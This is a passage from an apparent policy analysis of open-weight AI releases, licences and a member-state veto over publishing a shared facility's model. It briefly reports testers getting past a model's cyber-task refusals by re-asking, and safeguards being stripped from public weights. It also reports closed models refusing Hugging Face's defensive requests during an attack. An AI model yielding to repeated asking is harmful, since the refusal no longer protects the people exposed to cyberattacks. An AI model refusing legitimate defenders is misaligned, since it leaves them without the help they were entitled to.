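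Releasing a model openly also does not guarantee updates. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a state that always trails the leaders is harmed more over time, because its whole economy uses weaker models while the leaders earn the revenue that funds the next generation. They expect the gap to widen further if the best models start to do AI research. The lags measured in 2026 show no clear sign of that yet. The argument is strongest for a state that has stopped training AI specialists, since it could neither judge a new foreign model nor improve an old one if the releases ended.

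Licences can restrict use even when the developer can't recall the file. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama licence bars most military applications. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two conditions in Moonshot's licence. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. The first condition could easily affect a national cloud company that hosts the model for a government.

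It is less clear whether anyone could enforce these terms. RedMonk notes that lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights. A defence ministry could probably ignore a foreign licence without losing the model, whereas a company with business abroad would be more careful. Licences thus make access to open models somewhat less secure for companies than for the state.

### A veto over release

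Some governments will worry more about who else gets a model than about missing out on it themselves. AISI explains that a developer who keeps a model closed and offers it through an interface can monitor requests, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and run copies unmonitored. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

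Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 could already build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users, for about $1,000 per attack.

A state can't avoid this harm by staying out of the facility. If the members publish a dangerous model, criminals can use it against members and non-members alike, so the loss doesn't count against joining. The risk may even be a reason to join. If membership gave a state a 10% chance each year of preventing €1 billion of damage to itself, that would be worth €100 million, as much as the example assigned to a say over training. A national veto over release would protect the state most reliably, so it might insist on one here while accepting majority votes on how to divide the machines.

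However, blocking a release keeps a capability from the public only until another developer publishes an equal model. For cyberattack skills, the lags suggest this would take about four to seven months if the blocked model were on par with the best closed models. AISI treats that interval as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use those closed models to repair their systems first. A veto over publishing the facility's model offers no protection if equal or better models can already be downloaded.

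Blocking a release also hurts defenders. During an attack on Hugging Face, safeguards on closed models blocked the company's requests for help, so it used one of Z.ai's open GLM models to respond. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, quoted with Delangue in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week as criminal gangs can. On that view, a few months' delay is worthwhile, at least for the most dangerous skills.

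Developers have tried less drastic measures than refusing to publish. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That reduction is modest, given that the release is permanent. Still, a facility whose members agreed on such exclusions before training would have fewer reasons to dispute publication afterwards.

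If each of ten members could block a release alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, about 40% of releases would be blocked. The members could limit these vetoes by letting each one expire once another developer had published a model with similar scores on agreed safety tests. An objector would then keep its veto for as long as the veto had any effect, and the others would know they wouldn't have to wait forever.

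Even an absolute veto over release would be less effective the more copies of the model existed. If all ten members held the weights at home, and each had a 2% chance a year of leaking or deliberately publishing them, the model would have about an 18% chance of becoming public that year, however the members voted. A member that fears misuse should therefore want the weights in as few places as possible, though one worried about being cut off should want its own copy.
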